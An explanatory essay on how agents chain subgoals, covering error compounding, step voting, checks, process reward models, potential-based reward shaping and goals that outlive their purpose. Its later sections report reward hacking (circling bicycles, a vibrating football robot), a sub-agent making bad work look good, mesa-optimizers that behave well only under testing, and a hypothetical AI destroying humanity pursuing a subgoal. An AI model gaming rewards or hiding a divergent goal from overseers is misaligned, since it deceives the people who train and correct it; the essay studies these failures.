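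A small change to the example can make the robot loop forever. Suppose it can also move back towards the first room, and its subtask in the second room ends when it either reaches the goal or leaves the room. Unless the robot is already close to the goal, the shortest way to finish the subtask is to go back through a door. It then has to leave the first room again, and the cycle repeats. Each subtask meets its own description every time, but Hoare's rule of composition wouldn't have allowed the plan, because ending "at the goal or out of the room" doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches the goal.

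An agent can safely reuse a stored chain under these conditions:

- Each step's preconditions hold when it begins, because an earlier step guarantees them or because the agent has checked.
- No step disturbs anything that a later step needs.
- The stored conditions include everything the original solution relied on, including what was absent and which objects had to be different.
- The assumptions behind the chain still hold, and the agent will withdraw the chain if it learns that one has failed.
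- Every step comes to an end.
- If the agent wants the best result and not merely a workable one, it has compared the places where the chain might end by what they are worth for the present goal.

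## How errors grow along a chain and how checks contain them

A stored chain can meet all these conditions and still fail because the agent makes a mistake while carrying it out. Suppose each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The agent then completes n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for 10 steps, 37 per cent for 100 and 1 in 23,000 for 1,000.

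If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest chain that the agent can complete with probability s has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. An improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps can therefore make the chain ten times longer.

In written reasoning, an error often does less damage than this. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step in a language model's correct solution and had the model continue from there. The model ignored the error and still got the right answer in 45 per cent of cases, corrected it in 27 per cent, and reached a wrong answer in 28 per cent. If only 28 per cent of errors mattered, the 100-step chain would succeed about 76 per cent of the time. But these were questions the model could already answer. When an agent builds on its own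 intermediate results, an early error can spread without any visible sign. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a database query with a missing filter, which makes every later result wrong but consistent with the others.

### When a model sees its own errors

The formula also assumes that the error rate stays constant along the chain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on language models. Each model had a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so a model could fail only in execution.

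Five of the seven models in the main test were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models kept going for longer, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Earlier mistakes in the total can't explain this drop, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

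To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with one containing a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but smaller models still did worse than at the start, which suggests that length alone does some harm. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell even in the large models, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict text tends to continue in the same manner, so after a record full of errors, the most likely continuation is another error.

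Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they were trained by reinforcement learning, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the record. Deleting old turns helped the other models, because they needed only the latest total and the next word. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because they made errors while checking.

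Later work makes it doubtful that reasoning solves the problem in general. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the text lowered performance by 10 to 20 per cent. New attempts tended to contain errors similar in structure to the earlier ones, and neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking removed the effect.

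The running sum is an artificial task, and real agents have more ways to fail. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three benchmarks with more realistic tasks and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning. They couldn't control the record in those tasks, so the finding doesn't establish that the early errors caused the later ones.

### Voting on each step

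An agent can reduce the error rate by attempting each step several times. If three attempts are independent and each is right with probability 0.99, the majority is right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997

A chain of 100 such steps succeeds about 97 per cent of the time, for three times the work. If the agent instead ran the whole chain three times and voted only on the final result, needing two correct results, it would succeed 30 per cent of the time, less often than with a single run.

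Voting helps much less when the attempts fail together. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models shared failure as a hidden condition that changes the error rate of every attempt at once. Suppose one step in 200 makes every attempt fail, and independent errors bring the overall error rate up to the same 1 per cent. A majority vote among three attempts then completes the 100-step chain only 60 per cent of the time. More attempts can't raise this above 61 per cent, the chance that the chain contains no such step.

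Voting increases errors on some steps. If each attempt is wrong 60 per cent of the time and the wrong attempts agree, a majority of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time, and larger votes are wrong more often. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that repeated samples from one model settle on its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. On open-ended problems, though, wrong answers may differ from one another, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

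Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports on three models that were each about 82 per cent accurate. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have reached about 91 per cent, but the gain was only about one percentage point. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Multiple-choice questions probably make such agreement more likely, because they offer few wrong answers.

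### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each subtask was a single move. A fresh call to a language model received the position of the discs, the previous move and the strategy, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The call didn't include the rest of the history, so old errors couldn't accumulate in the text.

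The program collected responses for each move until one answer had k more votes than any other. If a response is right with probability p, and all the wrong responses agree, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues found error rates of around one in a thousand for short responses. With exactly that rate and independent errors, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of an error on one move | Chance of completing every move correctly |
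|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35 per cent |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9 per cent |

The expected cost of the whole task is approximately

c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1))

- c is the cost of one response.
- s is the number of steps.
- k is the lead required.
- v is the share of responses that the program keeps.
- p is the chance that a response it keeps is right.

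With k at 3, p at 0.999 and almost no discarded responses, this comes to about 3.2 million responses. The lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of s, so the cost rises only slightly faster than the length of the task. Larger subtasks can be far more expensive, because a vote counts only when a whole sequence of moves matches another exactly. With m moves per subtask, the cost formula is also divided by p^(m−1). At 10,000 moves per subtask, a lead of 2 would be enough, but the task would cost nearly 15,000 times as much as with single moves.

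The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini with a lead of 3, and the system completed every move correctly. They discarded responses that were misformatted or longer than 750 tokens, because accuracy fell to around 90 per cent for responses much longer than usual. Discarding them also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Before the full run, they tried the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. This is weak evidence that errors are independent between runs. At one error per thousand moves, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if each error had a one in ten chance of recurring, the two runs would have no errors in common about a third of the time.

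One move in the full run, move 10,241, was unusually hard to settle and needed 18 votes. In some responses, the model misidentified the top disc on a peg and tried to put disc 13 onto disc 2, which is illegal. These responses gave two different resulting positions, and because each vote covered both the move and the position, the wrong votes were split. The right answer might have needed even more votes if the wrong responses had all given the same position.

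Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition in advance. Every prompt contained the strategy of alternating between moving the smallest disc one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disc. They acknowledge that a short program could follow this strategy perfectly, but they wanted to test execution alone. The experiment therefore shows that voting can keep a very long chain accurate when somebody has already divided it into easy steps.

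In a preliminary experiment, models also proposed ways to split up multiplication problems and voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit test problems and 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. Choosing how to split a problem can still add errors. In *VERIFY-RL* (2026), 21.6 per cent of a language model's decompositions of calculus problems failed at least one of three tests, which checked whether the parts were easier than the whole, whether solving them helped, and whether the connection between them was genuine.

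### Checking at a subgoal

A check can reject an answer that every attempt agrees on, because it compares the result with a description of what the agent wanted, whereas a vote only compares the attempts with one another. For instance, a test of the puzzle's rules would have immediately rejected placing disc 13 on top of disc 2.

Subgoals are natural places for checks because each one describes what should be true when it is reached. A traveller who wants to be at the airport by ten with her passport can look at the clock and in her bag before she joins the queue. If something is wrong, she knows the fault occurred earlier, and she hasn't yet taken any further steps that depend on it. PLANEX made checks like these before each action.

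An agent that checks more often wastes fewer steps but spends more effort on checking. For example, an agent might run a 100-step chain in which each step succeeds with probability 0.99. It can return to the last successful check and repeat the steps after it. Every check is perfect and takes as much effort as five steps.

| When the agent checks | Expected steps | Expected cost of checks | Total |
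|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 273 | 14 | 287 |
| After every ten steps | 111 | 55 | 166 |
| After every step | 101 | 505 | 606 |

An agent should check every step if checks take almost no time or compute, but when they take a lot, it is better to check only at subgoals set every few steps.

Real checks sometimes pass a wrong result. If a step is right with probability p and the check accepts every right result and a fraction f of wrong ones, an agent that retries until something passes ends up with a right result with probability

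p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

For p of 0.99 and f of 0.1, this is about 0.999, which raises the success rate of 100 steps from 37 to 90 per cent. But when p is 0.5, it is 0.91, and further retries don't help, because the agent stops at the first result that passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in programming tasks where tests covered only some of the ways a program could be wrong. Weaker models also wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of retries could match a sufficiently strong model's first attempt. When the researchers penalised wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

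A check also catches only the errors that violate the description it uses. In the passport case, checking for "at the airport by ten" would have missed the problem.

### Detecting, retrying and replanning

An agent detects an error when it notices that it hasn't reached its subgoal. It can then retry the same part, for example by catching the next train, or replan by looking for another way forward, such as a taxi.

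Repeated failure is evidence that the plan is wrong. Suppose a method works nine times in ten if it is sound and never if it isn't, and the agent starts out 95 per cent sure that it is sound. After one failure, the chance that it is unsound rises from 5 to 34 per cent, so another attempt is reasonable if it takes few resources. After two failures, the chance is 84 per cent, and the agent should probably replan.

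Language models can detect an error without being able to correct it. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning that contained artificial errors and their corrections. The models improved little, and even when one caught its own error, it often repeated the original mistake. The artificial errors also differed from those the models made themselves.

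The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison of three older models in which the rate of detecting errors didn't predict success in correcting them. GPT-3.5, which was right 66 per cent of the time, corrected 26.8 per cent of its errors, while the strongest model, right 94 per cent of the time, corrected only 16.7 per cent. One explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer errors, but the ones it does make are harder to fix. The comparison covered only three models, so the pattern may not hold for others. Even after corrections, the strongest model would still be right far more often than GPT-3.5.

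Retrying also requires a way to return to an earlier state. Clearing an agent's memory won't restore a deleted file or unsend a message. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context together with the state of its controlled environment, so that the agent can return to both and try again. The agent keeps information from earlier attempts, which can help it avoid the same failure. Given what Cheng and colleagues found, a short note of what failed may be safer than a full record of the attempt, though their experiments don't test this in AgentRewind's system.

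### Scoring a step by the progress it makes

Some steps have no simple test. A line in the middle of a proof, for example, may look promising without completing any subgoal that a program can verify. Researchers therefore train process reward models, which score intermediate steps. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), researchers first had people label the steps, and later sampled many continuations of a partial solution and counted how many reached the right answer.

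That count estimates the value of the partial solution, in the same sense as the value of being at the station. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed scoring a step by how much it changes this value:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability of reaching a correct final answer from partial solution s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after adding step a. Suppose one step lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A program that ranks steps only by the resulting probability ranks the first step higher, even though that step made a correct answer less likely. Progress, measured as Q(s, a) − V(s), is −0.05 for the first step and +0.20 for the second. Setlur and colleagues combine both measures so that the search keeps promising solutions without overlooking useful steps.

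The changes in the probability of success along a solution add up to the final outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus the probability at the start, as *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) also notes. For the traveller's successful trip, the changes from home to the meeting are 0.036, 0.081, 0.09 and 0.10, which total 0.307, or 1 − 0.693. If these changes are used as rewards, a detour that lowers her chances and then restores them earns nothing overall, whereas a fixed bonus for each subgoal could reward it.

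The probability of success depends on which model or procedure finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues showed that measuring progress with the model being trained adds nothing to training on final answers alone. They use another model or procedure, called the prover, which must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a good step raises the original model's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.15. If the prover makes four attempts with that model and keeps any correct one, its chance of success rises from 0.19 to 0.48, so the step's effect is easier to see. With 100 attempts, the chance rises from 0.994 to almost 1, so the step seems to make little difference.

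In experiments on mathematics problems, searching with progress scores was over 8 per cent more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with a model that scored only final answers. Reinforcement learning with progress scores needed only one-sixth to one-fifth as much data as with final-answer scores.

Since then, researchers have extended the method to agents that act over many turns. *AgentPRM* (2025) scores both how promising an agent's position is and how much progress its latest action made. For example, an agent trying to post on a website may have to leave the page it wants and log in first, and that detour should receive credit.

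In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), Auzina, Strüber and colleagues used the agent's own beliefs, instead of a separate model, to score each question in games of Twenty Questions. They trained small models by rewarding each question according to the change in the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the secret word. On 433 new words, a four-billion-parameter model succeeded 33.7 per cent of the time, compared with 24.4 per cent after training with a standard method that rewarded whole games. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, succeeded 14.4 per cent of the time. The method needs the correct answer only during training.

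When calculating rewards, Auzina and colleagues ignored falls in the probability, which made training more stable. But falls then no longer offset the rewards for rises, so a model could in principle gain reward by repeatedly lowering and raising the probability. Their penalties for extra and repeated questions discourage this.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives progress scores by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning, without labels for individual steps. On five agent benchmarks, these scores performed as well as or better than those from competitive trained reward models. The paper does not include controlled tests of how accurately the scores measure progress, which it leaves to later work.

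Noise limits all methods that estimate progress by sampling. With eight continuations and a true success rate of one half, the estimated rate has a standard error of 0.18. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25, so a real gain of 0.1 can easily be missed.

A trained scorer can also be systematically wrong. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that current scorers often give high marks to plausible but incorrect steps. One reason is that correct steps dominate the training data, because even a failed solution usually contains many of them before its first serious error. An agent trained against such a scorer may learn to write steps that merely look right, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. Also rewarding the verified final answer, as Setlur and colleagues do, gives the agent some reason to prefer steps that work.

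## When a subgoal is pursued for its own sake

Rewarding an agent for intermediate steps also risks making it keep pursuing a step that no longer leads to anything. This can happen if the agent stored how much a subgoal is worth but not why, or if someone rewarded it for reaching the subgoal itself. It can also happen if the process that shaped the agent, such as evolution, favoured the subgoal because of a result the agent never had in mind.

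Suppose the traveller has learned her values by trial and has no model of the trip. The meetings stop for good, but nobody tells her. Every link works on these trips, so she arrives each time and finds an empty room. As before, she moves the value of each state halfway towards the value of the next one.

| Wasted trips so far | Home | Station | Airport | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 72.9 | 81 | 90 |
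| One | 71.1 | 77.0 | 85.5 | 45 |
| Two | 74.0 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 22.5 |
| Three | 77.6 | 73.2 | 43.9 | 11.3 |
| Four | 75.4 | 58.6 | 27.6 | 5.6 |

After one wasted trip, only the plane has lost value. The other states have gained value, because the trip went smoothly and the state after each one still looked valuable. After three wasted trips, she values being at home and ready to set out more than she did when the meetings were real. The loss moves back along the chain one state per trip, just as the original gain did.

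### A design in which the value lapses

The cleanly causal goal system that Yudkowsky described in *Creating Friendly AI* would avoid this delay. In his worked example, choosing an action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not choosing it has 8.94, so A is worth 14.81 more. An event E with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A is therefore worth 12.29. If a change further along the chain lowers A's desirability to 19, its advantage falls to 10.06 and the value of E falls to 8.35. E's value updates automatically because it comes only from the prediction that E will lead to A.

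In such a system, the agent sees nothing desirable in a subgoal that doesn't lead to the final goal, so it doesn't have to reject that subgoal in favor of the final goal.

Yudkowsky still expected failures, including one he called "subgoal stomp", in which an agent pursues a subgoal in a way that damages the final goal. In his example, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the problem, killing everyone, including the person who asked.

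This could happen because the AI predicts that more computers will help with the proof but doesn't look far enough ahead to work out what else the conversion will do. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI use simple warning signs, such as the mass of matter an action would affect, to decide when to devote more computation to consequences. He also argues that an AI able to rebuild the solar system could notice that people object, and that its designers would see many smaller mistakes of the same kind first.

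It could also happen because the designers made the proof the AI's final goal. They wanted the proof for some purpose and would not have killed for it, but they gave the AI neither the purpose nor the limit. This seems the more serious danger, because greater intelligence would help an AI that had overlooked a consequence, but would only make an AI with the wrong final goal better at achieving that goal.

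Subgoals can also go out of date while a change is still spreading through the system. Yudkowsky considers an agent that only has to achieve its final goal once. After it succeeds, every action has a value of zero. The agent might stop, act at random, or carry on with whichever subgoals it had not yet cancelled.

Habits can have the same effect. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a programmer asks an AI the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. One evening he asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "six-thirteen" because it is used to starting with a six. Yudkowsky proposes recording where each shortcut came from, so that the system can withdraw it when the reason for it no longer holds, much as Doyle's truth maintenance system withdraws beliefs.

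The study proposes a design without reporting a working system, and the design relies on keeping what the agent wants separate from what it does out of habit. People often asked Yudkowsky whether an AI with curiosity as a subgoal might come to find curiosity more interesting than its final goal. He replied that this makes sense for humans but not for his design, in which a successful line of thought may get more computing time but can't change the final goal. He noted that positive feedback in a neural network could wipe out entire systems of thought. Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks whose training adjusts their skills and aims together, so they don't have this separation by default.

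### Motives and rules that outlive their purpose

People don't cleanly separate means from ends either. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, another essay by Yudkowsky, points out that English uses the same word for both, as when someone "wants" to save his sister's life and "wants" to give her penicillin.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that many adult motives began as means to something else, and that a motive can become independent of the one it grew out of. For example, a man who goes to sea to earn a living may come to love it, and still long for it years later when he is a rich banker with no need of a sailor's wages. A skilled workman may keep doing careful work when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it, and even when it loses him money.

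Allport also cited an experiment in which a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a substance that dries to a film on the skin. The rats scratched to relieve the irritation and kept scratching after their ears had healed.

The banker may not be a clear case, since the sea might now give him something else, such as rest or the company of old friends. It would then still be a means, but to a different end. The rats are harder to explain this way, but a scratching habit is very different from an adult's love of his work. Many people also leave a job they did for the money and never miss it, and the theory doesn't predict which means will become ends.

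In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar process in organisations, which he called the displacement of goals. An office works only if its officials follow the rules reliably. According to Merton, it therefore teaches them to care about the rules more than the work strictly requires, just as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. The officials then come to treat the rules as ends in themselves, and apply them even where doing so defeats the rules' purpose.

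Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials ruled that Balchen couldn't yet become a citizen because he had not lived in the country continuously for five years. He had been away in Antarctica with an American expedition. An office that taught its staff to care less about rules might have treated him more sensibly, but it would also have been less reliable in ordinary cases.

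Yudkowsky's essay *Lost Purposes* (2007) claims that people rarely lose track of plans they devised themselves. Someone who drives to the supermarket for chocolate has to open his car door to get there, but if the supermarket has no chocolate, he doesn't keep opening and shutting the door. An organisation, however, can only reward what it can measure, so it may end up paying a person for each time he opens a car door, and that person has no reason to care whether anyone gets chocolate. The essay describes a Soviet shoe factory that exceeded its quota by making large numbers of tiny shoes.

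However, the people in these stories may not have lost their own purposes. The man at the car door wants his pay, and the factory's managers want to meet their quota. The organisation's goal fails because it depends on people with other goals, whereas Merton's officials sincerely value the rule.

*Lost Purposes* allows that a single person can go wrong when someone else taught him the method. A swordsman who has learned when to parry, but not why, may not notice when parrying won't help. Time probably matters too. The driver remembers the chocolate because he thought of it half an hour ago, but Allport's sailor had years to grow attached to the sea.

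### Extra reward that cancels out

A learning agent that receives a reward only at its final goal may take a very long time to find that goal, so designers often add rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes two cases where this went wrong. In one, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards its destination and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start. In the other, a football-playing robot got a reward for touching the ball, so it learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

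The traveller's trip can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a designer trains an agent to make the trip and gives it a bonus of 10 each time it arrives at the airport. Trains also run back to the station, so the agent can go back and forth to collect the bonus repeatedly. The alternative in the last column subtracts 10 from the agent's reward each time it goes back.

| Move | Plain bonus | Alternative |
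|---|---|---|
| Station to airport | +10 | +10 |
| Airport to station | 0 | −10 |
| Station to airport | +10 | +10 |
| Airport to station | 0 | −10 |
| Total for two rounds | 20 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, each round earns 10, so ten rounds earn as much as the meeting, which is worth 100. Without a deadline or discounting, the agent can always earn more by going round again, so it never has a reason to board the plane. With the alternative, going round earns nothing, so the agent does better by going to the meeting.

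The alternative is an example of potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the table, Φ is 10 for the airport and 0 for the station. Over a journey through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, all the potentials in the middle cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

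A loop ends in the state where it began, so its total extra reward is zero, however long it is. A trip from s₀ to a state with zero potential earns an extra reward of −Φ(s₀), whatever route it takes. The total reward for every such trip changes by the same amount, so the best plan stays the same.

The designer can use this to guide the agent along the whole chain. Suppose the potentials are 0 at home, 5 at the station, 10 at the airport, 15 on the plane and 0 at the meeting. The agent then receives a reward of 5 for each of the first three steps. The last step subtracts 15 and adds the 100 for the meeting, so the total reward for the trip is 100.

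Every place where a trip can end needs the same potential. If the agent could give up at the airport and keep its 10, doing so would be worth more than giving up at home, although neither gets it to the meeting. When the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ, the formula becomes F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the potentials still cancel.

Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a designer knows nothing else about the problem, potential-based rewards are the only extra rewards sure to leave the best policy unchanged. The reason is easiest to see when outcomes are certain and there is no discounting. If the extra rewards for a trip between two places total 5 more by taxi than by train, the agent will take the taxi even when the train is really better by 3. Extra rewards are therefore safe in every such problem only if they add up to the same total on all routes between the same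 two states, and any rewards with that property are differences of potentials.

The theorem covers the best policy and doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn it. Poorly chosen potentials can slow learning by leading the agent the wrong way, and an agent that stops learning early may still overvalue the airport. Potential-based shaping also preserves whichever policy is best under the original reward, so it wouldn't help if the designers had made the Riemann Hypothesis the final goal.

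### Handing a subgoal to a search

An agent may also give a subgoal to another program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers an agent that designs houses and starts a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. The sub-agent has no reason to leave room for the bedrooms. In a more extreme example, an agent that wants to save the world starts a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent may suggest plans that look like ordinary ways of making money but would destroy the world to make more.

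The sub-agent responsible for the stairs should care about them only as part of a house, within the implicit constraints that Wentworth and Lorell say come with an instrumental goal. But if the agent gives it the entire goal of building a good house, the sub-agent faces the same problem the agent started with. If the agent instead rewards the sub-agent according to the agent's estimate of the stairs, the sub-agent can gain by making bad stairs look good. Demski and Garrabrant think these difficulties may be manageable when the agent chooses its subgoals explicitly and knows how to delegate them.

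An agent could avoid having a sub-agent by searching a list of staircase designs for the best one. This works for stairs, but some problems are too hard for the agent to divide up in advance. It may then have to search for a program that solves the problem, and that program may itself run a search. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer. The agent picks the program because it scores well in the cases the agent checks, so the program's goal only has to match the agent's goal in those cases. The program's goal also has to be easier to search for than the agent's, or the program would be no help. An agent searching for a program that makes good pizza might therefore find one that aims at kneading dough.

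If the agent tests its staircase programs only on large plots of land, a program that makes stairs as wide as possible may do as well as one that makes good stairs for the house. The agent can't tell which it has picked until it has to build on a narrow plot, where the first program's stairs would take up the living room.

More testing doesn't always reveal the problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine looking for a program that prints only 1s, when printing a single 0 would be a disaster and nobody can understand the code. Some programs print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. As program length increases, the longest possible wait before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of that length, so no algorithm can give a testing time that is always long enough.

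This is an informal survey, and the result about testing applies to programs chosen without any knowledge of how they work. Its main real example is the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want. Kobayashi and colleagues' networks came to represent subgoals that nobody had labelled, but the experiments don't show a network pursuing a subgoal at the expense of the task.

### Whether the drift is a defect

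An agent that keeps pursuing a useless subgoal is making a mistake by the standard of its original final goal, but some of the rules people most admire may have begun this way. In a written conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a child whose parents punish him for stealing. The child could learn "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". At five years old he is bad at judging when he will get caught, so "never steal" works better. He settles on that rule and never tries another as an adult.

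Suppose a stolen biscuit is worth 1 to the child and a punishment is worth −5. If his parents catch him nine times in ten, even when he thinks it is safe, stealing is worth 1 − 4.5, or −3.5. As an adult, he might judge the risk so well that he would get caught only one time in fifty, and stealing would be worth 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. An agent that recalculated would start to steal. But if he stored "never steal" without the reason, he remains honest, which is slightly worse for him by his original standard and better for everyone else.

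Yudkowsky accepts that a child could learn an arbitrary rule this way, such as never pressing a certain red button. He doesn't think this explains honesty, because people have inborn abilities for dealing with cheating. They solve a logic puzzle more easily, for example, when it is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers. Evolution gave people many such local instincts because they are easier to build than a general goal with the knowledge needed to pursue it. A dislike of rotten food is simpler than a wish for descendants combined with the knowledge that rotten food leads to fewer of them. He therefore expects that punishing an AI for stealing, using anything like present training methods, wouldn't give it the aversion to stealing that a child develops.

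The conversation doesn't settle which explanation is right for children, and Yudkowsky says he isn't an expert on child development. But the answer matters for AI, because if Alexander's explanation is right, designers might be able to use drift to give a system rules that it keeps even once it could profit by breaking them.

Alexander also asks whether an AI trained on the video game Minecraft, with rewards for finding diamonds or killing dragons, would develop drives for useful subgoals such as collecting food and tools. Yudkowsky answers that training would tend to remove such a drive if it reduced the AI's rewards in situations the AI met during training. On this view, a subgoal survives as a drive separate from the goal if the two always went together in training, as with the child who always got caught.

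Keeping a rule against one's own calculations can also serve the final goal. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky recommends that a young AI never hide anything from its programmers. This rule is only a subgoal, but the AI should keep it even when hiding something seems useful, because its judgement is likely to be wrong. Let q be the probability that an apparent exception is a real one, G the gain from breaking the rule correctly and L the loss from breaking it by mistake. Breaking the rule pays only if

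q × G > (1 − q) × L

If q is 0.9, G is 1 and L is 20, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 2, so the AI should keep the rule even though nine in ten apparent exceptions are real. In those nine cases, it would look much like Merton's officials, following a rule where it does no good.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, goes further in *Value Formation*, with a model in which all of an agent's values grow out of rules for action. The process that shapes the agent, such as evolution or training, accepts only changes that immediately improve performance. It first gives the agent many simple rules, such as "in this situation, do that", and later the ability to plan. It doesn't connect planning directly to the reward, because that would bypass the rules, which contain knowledge the agent has nowhere else.

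The agent therefore uses its planning ability to work out what its own rules are for. A rule for playing chess refers only to pieces and positions, so the agent concludes that it values winning at chess, regardless of why it learned to play. It then looks for aims that would explain several rules at once. In one of Ruthenis's examples, a man who grew up liking expensive cars and silk pillows decides that he really values status, and would happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. He infers an end from its means, which is the reverse of how the Bellman equation passes value back from an end to the means.

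The result depends on the order of events. Ruthenis imagines someone who likes looking at pictures of spiders and reading about them, but is frightened when one is near. In a country with few spiders, he rarely feels this fear, and he concludes that he likes spiders. If he then moves somewhere full of them, he may decide that he likes them only from a distance, or he may suppress the fear. If he had grown up there, he might only have found them quite interesting.

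If values form this way, the agent has no earlier final goal to drift away from. Only the process that shaped it had a goal, or behaved as if it did. Ruthenis expects the agent's final values to differ from what training rewarded. Designers would count that as a failure, but the agent would not, just as people who use contraception don't usually feel they are failing, even though evolution selected for reproduction.

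The model is an untested thought experiment, and it may imply that too many skills are values. Ruthenis tentatively concludes that knowing how to fold a blanket should count as a very weak value. But most people who can fold a blanket seem to want to do it only when they want the blanket put away.
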